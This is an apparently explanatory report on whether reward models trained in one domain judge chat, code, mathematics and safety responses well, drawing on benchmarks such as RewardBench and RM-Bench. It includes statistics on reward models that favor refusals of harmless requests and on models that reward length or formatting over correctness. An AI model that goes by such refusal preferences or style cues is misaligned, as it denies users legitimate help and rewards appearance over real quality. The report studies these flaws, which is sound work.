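# Do reward models generalize across chat, coding, mathematics and safety?

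## What does a reward model learn, and what would it mean for that to carry over to another domain?

A reward model is a language model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on preferences, which a person or an automatic check provides by comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. Developers then use the scores to train a second language model, the policy, which an optimizer adjusts so that its responses score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped produce chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses, including filtering training data and choosing the best of several candidate answers.

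A single policy has to chat, write code, solve mathematics problems and refuse dangerous requests. Each of these is a domain, a kind of task with its own prompts and its own standard of a good answer. Preferences are easier to collect in some domains than in others, because almost anyone can say which of two travel tips is more useful, but comparing two proofs takes someone who can follow them. Developers would therefore benefit if a reward model trained in one domain could judge responses in another. That depends on what the model learns during training.

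### From language model to scoring model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. This list, called the hidden state, encodes the text up to that point. The model's output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace the output layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this construction for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

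Reward models are built from language models because a reward model "needs to understand language", as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) puts it. The new layer that produces the score holds only a few thousand weights in a model that may have billions. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, but *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), a study of reward models on unfamiliar kinds of data, cites several lines of evidence that such fine-tuning does not teach a language model new concepts. If that is right, whatever a reward model can recognise in a proof or a program comes mostly from pretraining, and preference training determines which of those features raise the score.

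The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x with a chosen response A and a rejected response B. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict:

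loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the judge had picked the other response, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would be about 1.70. Training changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the judge rejected, so the unexpected choice changes them more than four times as much as the expected one.

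A reward model can lower this loss by using any feature of the text that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether a sound argument or a tidy list of headings, because the loss has no separate term for accuracy, helpfulness or safety.

The labels are also noisy. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers whose preferences the models had seen and 69.6% on the held-out group. Transferring to new people, with the kind of task unchanged, therefore lowered accuracy by about three points.

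### Why raw scores cannot be compared across domains

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 fit the example above exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward model could add 100 to every mathematics response and subtract 100 from every chat response without changing its training loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, calls this a well-known under-specification issue. It also proves that two reward functions differing only by such a shift have the same optimal policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning, where a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. InstructGPT's developers shifted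 all scores by a single constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but this does not change the offsets between prompts.

The offsets matter when scores are compared across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to score a pool of rated responses to 378 prompts, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. It then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, and selected again. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but changed between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The average helpfulness of the selection fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the raw offsets held some useful information about which prompts had good answers, although the pairwise loss does not guarantee this. In a training experiment in the same paper,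 the model with the best accuracy within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%) selected a worse set across prompts than a model that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

Training on pairs of responses to different prompts would determine the offsets, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that no theoretical requirement limits comparisons to a single prompt. In practice, though, both responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so an average score of 3 on mathematics and 1 on chat doesn't show which domain the model judges better. Pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, can be compared across domains because it only compares scores within a prompt.

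### Reward models that do more than output one number

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model explains which of two responses is better, then outputs a letter for its choice. The probability it assigns to that letter is the score.

Some reward models for mathematics and code are trained on correctness. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution by how likely it is to be correct, and a process reward model scores each step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that outcome labels come from the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty argument counts as correct in training. The textbook also warns that people use these terms loosely. A scalar model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is still a Bradley-Terry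 model, even if its developers call it something else.

### What "better" means in chat, code, mathematics and safety

In chat, the better response is factual, on topic and useful to the person who asked. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, look for a thorough and correct answer to an open-ended request. Malik and colleagues separately test for subtle factual errors and for answers that stray from the question. Beyond these qualities, which response is better is largely a matter of taste. *RMGAP* (2026) argues that most reward model tests wrongly assume everyone has the same preferences, when users want different things from the same prompt.

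Code has a firmer standard, which is whether the program does what the request specified. Lambert and colleagues pair working code with a buggy version of it in six programming languages. These pairs test only functional correctness, and a working program can still be slow, insecure or hard to read.

For mathematics, the standard is a correct derivation. Test pairs usually contain a correct solution and an incorrect one, which may differ by one sign in the middle of a page. Labeling the solutions also takes care. Automatic extraction of final answers is brittle, so Malik and colleagues used majority voting among model answers to find candidate problems and then checked every item by hand.

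In safety, unlike the other three domains, the same response can be right or wrong depending on the request. A polite refusal is the better answer when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but the worse one when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process. Lambert and colleagues include both kinds of request, with 250 pairs built on harmless questions that contain alarming words. A reward model that had learned only to prefer refusals would do well on the dangerous requests and fail on the harmless ones.

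### How to read a source-by-target table

The basic tool for studying transfer is a table of accuracies. Each row is a source domain S, which supplies the preferences used to train a reward model, and each column is a target domain T, used to test it. The cell A(S, T) gives the model's accuracy on T after training on S. The diagonal cells, where S and T are the same, show performance within a domain, and the rest show performance on unfamiliar domains.

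A single accuracy score means little by itself. Suppose a reward model trained on chat gets 72% of code pairs right. That is better than guessing, which would give 50% (or 25% in tests that ask for the best of four responses), but the underlying language model may have favoured working code before it saw any preferences. If it already scored 70%, training on chat added two points; if it scored 55%, training added seventeen. This report calls that change transfer. The score also needs to be compared with that of the same language model trained on code preferences. If the code-trained model reaches 74%, the chat-trained model is already close to the best this language model can do on these pairs. If it reaches 95%, the chat-trained model is 23 points short.

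Clymer and colleagues combine these comparisons into one number, (S − Z) / T, where S is the accuracy of the source-trained model, Z that of the untrained model and T that of the model tuned on the target. In both cases above, S is 72%. The result is about 0.23 when Z is 55% and T is 74%, and about 0.02 when Z is 70% and T is 95%.

Both outer comparisons need care. A language model without preference training has no scoring layer, so researchers need a stand-in for Z. Clymer and colleagues use the response to which the language model assigns the higher probability. Others prompt the model to choose, and the two methods can disagree. A model trained on the target may rely on quirks of the target data, which makes the ceiling look too high. To limit this, Clymer and colleagues tuned on at most 650 target examples and, for some tests, on a version of the data with giveaway cues removed.

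*MASPRM* (2025) trained a process reward model on one of two mathematics datasets and used it on the other, to guide a search for answers by several cooperating language-model agents. The share of problems solved was 3.9 to 9.3 points lower than with a reward model trained on the target dataset, but 5.4 to 11.1 points higher than with a search guided by the policy's own probabilities. Whether the transfer looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on which comparison is reported.

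### What a correct judgment in a new domain requires

To rank two responses from an unfamiliar domain for the right reason, a reward model has to apply that domain's standard and have the knowledge to check whether each response meets it. It also has to avoid being misled by surface cues, which are features such as length, formatting or familiar wording that were correlated with quality in the training data but don't themselves make a response good.

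A reward model can judge responses by the wrong standard even when it has all the knowledge it needs. For example, a model trained on chat pairs in which the more complete answer always won may score complete instructions for making a weapon above a refusal. A larger language model would not obviously help, since the problem comes from the preference data.

A reward model can also fail because it lacks knowledge. It may give high scores to proofs it can tell are valid, yet be unable to follow a particular valid proof. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a model that judges Spanish instructions badly because it saw little Spanish in pretraining, which is not evidence against the preference training. Model size matters for this problem. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs from online forums. As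 the training data grew, larger models kept improving on more of the tests with checkable answers, including code and mathematics, while smaller models improved little or not at all.

Surface cues are the hardest to detect because they often favor the correct response. If correct solutions in the target domain also happen to be longer, a model that scores length will appear to assess mathematics. Its accuracy will stay high until someone tests it on pairs where the shorter solution is correct.

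Results on a fixed test can hide all of these faults. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched a large pool for the response pairs on which two reward models disagreed most, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which reward model was right. The reward model at the top of Malik and colleagues' ranking came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. That figure doesn't measure everyday accuracy, because the pairs were chosen to be extreme and the judge was itself a language model. But the result suggests that a high rank on one set of pairs is weak evidence about performance on another.

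### Shared concepts or local features

Researchers disagree about whether what a reward model learns in one domain should carry over to others. Some think it should, because preferences express concepts common to all domains. On this view, people want true, relevant and complete answers whether they ask about a recipe or an integral, so a model that learns this from one kind of comparison should be able to apply it to others. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) bases its method, DIAL, on the premise that preferences "convey domain-agnostic concepts". Wang and colleagues likewise aim for a unified representation of human preferences. Their most striking evidence is a reward model trained only on votes from a mathematics forum. It predicted human preferences between chat responses about as well as one trained on the whole StackExchange network of question-and-answer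 sites (62.9% against 62.8%), and did slightly better on a test spanning chat, code, mathematics and safety (75.0% against 72.5%).

Written criteria also seem to carry over between domains. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which has a language model judge responses against explicit criteria, reports that one general set was enough for mathematics, code, safety and factual accuracy. Adapting the criteria helped only with Chinese-language user preferences, where accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. This supports the idea that a common standard can be written down, but it doesn't show whether a scalar reward model would learn that standard from preference pairs.

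The opposing view is that a reward model learns whatever separated good from bad in its training data, and that much of this is specific to that data. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that most reward models are built for narrow domains and often generalize weakly across tasks. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that generalization can fail even within a domain. They trained a large model on labels from a smaller one, then tested both on other datasets about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one case the large model beat the smaller one by 0.33 points on the dataset it had trained on but fell 2.61 points behind on another helpfulness dataset. If a change of prompts and annotators can undo a gain, a change from chat to code might reduce performance even more.

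The mathematics-forum result also does not show how much the model learned from the votes and how much it had already learned, because Wang and colleagues compared forums with one another and with an existing reward model, but not with the language model before preference training. Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models typically favoured text to which a language model assigns high probability. This partly explained why a model they tuned to judge Python programming answers reached 84% on questions about American history, so that score does not by itself show that the model learned a general sense of quality.

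The two views may conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's hidden states close to their pretrained values while it learned from preferences. This method had the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons of performance on the source and on other datasets. They hypothesize that pretraining supplies broadly useful features and that training on a single source pulls the model away from them. If so, the network could contain shared concepts that its score doesn't depend on. For example, if the accurate answer is also the longer one in every training pair, a model can reach the same loss by scoring length as by scoring accuracy. Distinguishing the two requires pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one.

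## What do benchmarks split by category show?

Much of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed, public sets of test items for reward models. Several benchmarks sort the items into categories such as chat, code, mathematics and safety, and report an accuracy for each. A reward model that has learned a general standard of quality should do well in every category where it has also learned the necessary subject matter. But a category score also depends on who wrote the responses and how the benchmark's designers decided which response was better.

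### RewardBench

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories. In Chat (358 pairs), the chosen response usually comes from a stronger language model than the rejected one. For example, one set compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains pairs closer in quality, as well as trick items in which the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different question. Safety (740 pairs) mostly pairs refusals with harmful answers, and includes the 250 harmless but alarming questions mentioned earlier. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) covers code and mathematics.

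In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the faulty one. A reward model could therefore score well by telling human writing from machine writing, without following the mathematics. The chat pairs have a similar weakness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can succeed on such pairs by favoring the style of powerful language models.

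Scores were uneven across categories from the start. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat got 90.4% on Reasoning but 53.6% on Chat, barely better than guessing, while Tulu 2 DPO 7B got 71.8% on Reasoning and 97.5% on Chat. Both are chat models trained with direct preference optimization, and such models can also serve as reward models because the rise in a response's probability during training works as a score.

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, leaving little room for improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

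### RM-Bench and the nine comparisons

RM-Bench takes away most of the clues about authorship, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair except those built on dangerous requests. Its table of statistics lists 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 math and 228 code items. (The paper's text gives 183 chat items, and only that number fits the chat accuracies it reports.)

For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, and human annotators checked both versions. Each code or mathematics pair contains two solutions chosen from many samples, one that passed the unit tests or matched the known answer and one that failed. The safety items consist of 157 harmless questions, where a helpful reply should beat a refusal, and 284 dangerous ones, where a refusal should beat a harmful answer. The harmful answers come from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, so authorship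 could still help a reward model identify the better reply on the dangerous questions.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and bold type. Pairing each of the three chosen versions with each of the three rejected ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
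|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

RM-Bench reports average accuracy for three types of comparison. In a normal comparison, both responses have the same style. In an easy one, the correct response is more elaborate than the wrong one, and in a hard one, the wrong response is more elaborate.

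One item asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer is that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so it ranked the normal comparison correctly by 0.01. It gave 4.66 to a longer answer with the same mistake and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so it ranked the hard comparison incorrectly by 0.18. The extra clause changed the score far more than the error did.

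A reward model that responded only to style would get all the easy comparisons right, about half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones, for an average of about 50%. Some real models come close. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, scored 87.0% on easy, 54.2% on normal and 15.5% on hard comparisons.

### RewardBench 2

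Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The responses come from 20 language models and human writers. Each category has its own rule for deciding which answer is better.

| Category | Prompts | How the designers set the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate |
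| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Rejected responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Hand-made questions with several correct answers |

In every category except Ties, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so random guessing scores 25%. Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns a higher score there for ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for making that gap wider than the spread among the correct answers. The benchmark has no code category.

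Random guessing scores lower on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench, so similar scores on the two benchmarks can reflect different levels of performance. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model from Skywork AI, scored 60.6% on RM-Bench's math items and 62.8% on RewardBench 2's. The first score is about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the second is about halfway.

### How uneven one model's scores can be

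The same Skywork model had the highest overall score on RM-Bench in 2024, at 70.1%. This is the average of its scores on safety (95.7%), chat (69.5%), math (60.6%) and code (54.5%).

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
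| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

Across all categories, the model was right in 46.6% of hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Safety raised that average. On chat, math and code alone, accuracy on hard comparisons was 31.0%. When style favored the wrong response in those three categories, the model followed style about twice as often as content.

Style doesn't explain all of the unevenness, though. In the normal column, where both responses have the same style, accuracy still falls from 80.0% on chat to 56.9% on code. Such low accuracy on code was typical at the time. None of the 36 models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested got more than 60.5% of the normal code comparisons right.

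### Scores since 2024

Skywork AI's next series, Skywork-Reward-V2, improved on these results within a year. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama model is, like its predecessor, a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RM-Bench it ranked 97.0% of easy comparisons correctly, 95.0% of normal ones and 86.5% of hard ones, for an average of 92.8%. If that average weights the four categories equally, as the original RM-Bench scores do, no category can be below 71%, even with perfect scores in the other three, so code must have risen by at least 16 points over the 2024 model.

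RewardBench 2 shows the change by category.

| RewardBench 2 category | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9% | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 42.5% | 66.2% |
| Math | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| Safety | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Focus | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Ties | 74.1 | 81.2 |

The weak categories gained most, but the best and worst still differ by 32 points. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with checkable answers, the new model scored 89.3% in math and 78.6% in coding.

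The main difference between the two generations is the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators verified a small part of the collection, language models guided by those labels judged more of it, and reward models helped filter the rest. This left 26 million pairs for training. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the starting model.

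By task, 40.4% of the data is information seeking, 32.7% coding, 10.9% advice seeking and 7.5% mathematics. The model scores 96.7% on safety, although safety isn't a category in this breakdown. That isn't evidence of transfer from the other domains, because the breakdown sorts prompts by kind of task, and a request for bomb-making instructions could count as information seeking. The series also started from the data behind Skywork AI's earlier models, which were already strong on safety.

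Scores from 2026 are similarly high. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench averages for two general-purpose language models acting as judges, 93.8% for Gemini-3-Flash and 91.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. By the same arithmetic, Gemini-3-Flash must be above 75% in every category. The paper's own generative reward model, Mix-GRM, has 8 billion parameters and averaged 82.7%.

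Small differences in scores between papers mean little. For an updated version of the 2024 Skywork model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report an average of 64.7% on RM-Bench, while Zhang and colleagues report 72.4%. But the rise in hard accuracy from 46.6% to 86.5% is far too large to come from such discrepancies. The near-chance code scores and the strong influence of style in 2024 were therefore not fixed limits of scalar reward models.

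### Do category scores rise and fall together?

If one underlying ability drove all the category scores, models that did better on chat should also do better on math and code. The table gives Pearson correlations between the category scores, calculated from RM-Bench's published averages for 36 models. A correlation of 1 means that two scores fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

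| Categories | All 36 models | 20 highest-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Math and safety | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Code and safety | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Math and code | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Chat and safety | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Chat and math | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Chat and code | 0.32 | −0.11 |

Across all 36 models, every correlation is positive, so a model that is poor in one category tends to be poor in the others. Among the 20 best models, the chat score barely predicts the math or code score. Selection explains part of that drop, since a model that is weak in one category must be strong in another to reach the top 20. Code scores also varied little, from 48.6% to 59.4%, so chance accounts for a large share of the differences. Many of the models are closely related, so they don't count as 36 independent observations.

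Controlled training gives firmer evidence. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using each of two collections of preferences. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. When the starting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward model trained on Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on focus, while the one trained on Skywork scored 62.5% and 92.3%. Switching from Tulu to Skywork therefore raised focus by 16 points and lowered factuality by 13. The scores moved in the same directions for all five language models, which suggests that they don't both measure one general sense of quality.

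On math, however, the Skywork data raised scores for two of the five language models and lowered them for three. The choice of language model mattered more than the data. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on math, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9%.

How a reward model judges can also make it better at one kind of item than another. Zhang and colleagues divided the items of five benchmarks into those about preference and those about correctness. They then trained some generative reward models to consider many criteria and others to solve the problem before judging. After supervised training, the many-criteria version scored 1.1 points higher on preference than an ordinary generative model but 2.0 lower on correctness, while the problem-solving version scored 2.3 lower on preference and 0.6 higher on correctness. Further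 reinforcement learning reduced this trade-off. The problem-solving version then matched the many-criteria version on preference and scored 6.2 points higher on correctness.

### Why a weak category is not proof of failed transfer

Leading reward models usually train on all the domains at once. A third of the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 is coding, and Mix-GRM's 30,000 training examples include separate datasets for chat, code, math and safety. When such a model does badly on code, it is failing in a domain it trained on, so scores of 69.5% on chat and 54.5% on code can't show that a chat judge fails to generalize to code.

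The categories also differ in difficulty. A wrong program may differ from a right one by only a token or two, while a refusal has almost nothing in common with instructions for robbing a bank. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined Nemotron-340B-Reward, a large model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Only in safety did its correctness scores clearly separate chosen from rejected responses. In math and code, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily.

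RM-Bench's style test also differs between categories. In chat, the formatted version of a chosen response averages 423 tokens and the concise version 40. In code, the averages are 664 and 503. The wrong answer in a hard comparison is therefore longer by a much wider margin in chat than in code, so the two accuracies don't measure resistance to the same difference in length.

The underlying language model also affects category scores. Two small models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series were trained on the same preference data, one built on Qwen3-0.6B and the other on Llama-3.2-1B. On RewardBench 2, the Qwen version scored 71.6% on math and the Llama version 59.6%, although the Llama version was slightly ahead on factuality (60.9% against 58.2%). The preference data alone therefore doesn't explain the Llama version's lower math score.

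### What a high safety score can hide

Reward models usually score highest on safety, but they can get part of that score by detecting refusals. In RewardBench, the refusal is correct in 490 of the 740 safety pairs, and each pair counts equally, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 66%. In each RewardBench 2 safety item, the correct response declines, at least in part, and the other three comply, so the same model could score close to 100%.

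RM-Bench's safety score gives equal weight to harmless requests, which a model should answer, and dangerous ones, which it should refuse, so a reward model that always prefers refusals scores 50%. Reward models with similar safety scores can still make opposite errors. StableLM 2 12B Chat averaged 65.2% on safety, and a Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences averaged 62.3%. In normal comparisons, the StableLM model was right on 99.1% of the dangerous requests but only 38.2% of the harmless ones. The Tulu model was right on 29.8% of the dangerous requests and 94.3% of the harmless ones.

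Lambert and colleagues saw the same patterns on RewardBench. UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained for helpfulness, preferred the refusal in only 18% of one set of dangerous requests, but it was right on 94.8% of the harmless questions. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93% on the dangerous requests and 41.6% on the harmless questions. Starling-RM-34B scored 84% and 93.6%, so one model can do well on both. Readers need both scores to tell whether a reward model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones or just tends to favor refusing or complying.

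### Overlap between training and test prompts

A reward model's training data may also include the test prompts. RM-Bench took its prompts from public collections, including the MATH problems and the XSTest safety questions, and Malik and colleagues note that RM-Bench shares its prompt pool with RewardBench. Developers who build training data from public sources can easily include some of the same material. If they include more of it for one domain than for another, that alone will make the category scores differ.

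Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five, used a language model to separate real matches from common phrases, and found no further contamination. These careful checks for copied text could still miss a reworded test problem. New prompts reduce that risk, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses unpublished questions.

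### What a test of transfer would need

RM-Bench's published scores for four reward models come closer to a transfer experiment than its other scores. All four models are built on the same 13-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 2, and each was trained on 60,000 examples from a different dataset. The datasets are HH-RLHF (comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), StackExchange (votes on forum answers), Nectar (rankings by an AI judge) and Chatbot Arena (user votes). The table shows the models' accuracy in normal comparisons.

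| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety, should answer | Safety, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 67.3% | 90.1% |
| StackExchange | 67.2% | 51.2% | 53.7% | 89.2% | 49.2% |
| Nectar | 48.1% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 88.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% | 76.9% | 45.5% |

No dataset produced a model that could judge code. With 228 items, even 53.7% is within the range that guessing would often produce. The StackExchange reward model was probably trained on preferences about both programming and mathematics, since that network includes large forums for each, but it still did little better than chance in both domains. This suggests that the language model couldn't detect the errors, in which case the code results can't show whether a standard learned elsewhere would transfer to code. On refusals, by contrast, accuracy ranges from 45.5%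 to 90.1% with the same language model, so the variation comes from the preference data.

A single model's style preference could even reverse between categories. In chat, the Nectar model got 74.5% of easy comparisons and 15.9% of hard ones right, so it favored elaborate answers. In math, it got 32.1% of easy comparisons and 63.6% of hard ones right, so it favored plain answers.

These four models still don't meet most of the requirements for measuring transfer. Each one's training dataset mixes domains, so none isolates the effect of training on a single domain. A proper test would train one reward model on each domain, starting from the same language model and using the same number of preference pairs. It would also report the two baselines described earlier, which are the language model's accuracy before preference training and after training on the target domain.

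The test items would need changes too. Each domain should have enough items to detect a difference of a few points, and a model trained on that domain should be able to handle them. The wrong answer should be the longer or better formatted one equally often in every domain, with similar gaps in length. The safety items should keep the two kinds of request separate, and the prompts should be new. A reward model's scores could then show what it had carried from one domain to another, though they wouldn't settle whether a model that passed would also train a good policy.

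## Does a reward model trained on one domain judge the others well?

The evidence so far comes mostly from reward models trained on every domain at once. A few experiments isolate the training domain, or at least report one reward model's scores before and after extra training in a single domain. They cover only some pairs of training and test domains, mostly involving code.

### Extra code training for a general reward model

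Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, built a reward model to replace unit tests, which take a lot of work to write well, when training a language model to program. To get preference pairs, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests and saved the programs it wrote during training. This gave 52,574 pairs, each with a chosen program that passed every test and a rejected program that failed at least one. They then added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem.

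This training used only code, but the resulting model's RM-Bench scores also rose in chat and math. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, CodeScaler, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and gives the corresponding changes for two smaller versions.

| RM-Bench category | Skywork 8B | CodeScaler 8B | Change, 8B | Change, 4B | Change, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6% | 83.0% | +2.4 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
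| Math | 75.0% | 79.9% | +4.9 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Code | 73.6% | 76.9% | +3.3 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Safety | 96.5% | 96.4% | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

At all three sizes, math gained more than code did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgment in general.

But CodeScaler started from the Skywork model in the table. That model belongs to the series described in the previous section, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs from many domains. The new code pairs amount to about 0.2% of that number. So the experiment shows that a reward model that could already judge chat got slightly better at it after extra training on code, not that a reward model can learn to judge chat from code.

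That is still useful evidence, but the experiment lacks a control. The same Skywork model's scores might have risen just as much if it had trained on 52,574 carefully checked pairs from another domain, which would mean the gain came from the clean labels rather than from code.

Most of the improvement came in RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer. The 8B model gained 4.8 points there, 2.4 in normal comparisons and 0.7 in easy ones. The 1.7B model gained 7.0 points in hard comparisons and 0.9 in normal ones, and lost 1.1 in easy ones. A weaker preference for elaborate answers would produce this pattern even if the models were no better at judging the content of chat or mathematics answers. The 8B model's gain in normal comparisons, where style is equal, suggests that it also improved at judging content.

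The chat gain is also small in absolute terms. RM-Bench's statistics table lists 129 chat prompts. With nine comparisons each, 2.4 points is about 28 of 1,161 comparisons. Chat scores rose at all three model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the three models were tested on the same prompts. In safety, the starting model had only 3.5 points left to gain, so the flat score shows that code training did no harm but gives little evidence about whether it could help.

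The mismatched pairs may have contributed to the chat gain. Learning to reject a working program that solves the wrong problem teaches a model about relevance, which also matters in chat. Within code, adding these pairs raised the probability that a good response outscored a bad one from 0.911 to 0.990 on a held-out test that included mismatched programs. Testing the model trained without them on RM-Bench would show whether they also help in chat.

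Zhu and colleagues compare their result to earlier findings that code or math data improves language models in general. Those findings are less consistent than the comparison implies. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which they cite, trained policies, not reward models, and found that math training often made coding worse.

CodeScaler also rewarded length, despite being trained on test results. Incorrect programs that got the top score among several attempts at a problem were on average 28% longer than correct programs that got the top score on other problems. In one example, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97 and an incorrect one of 661 characters scored 7.53.

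### Four sets of human preferences and one starting model

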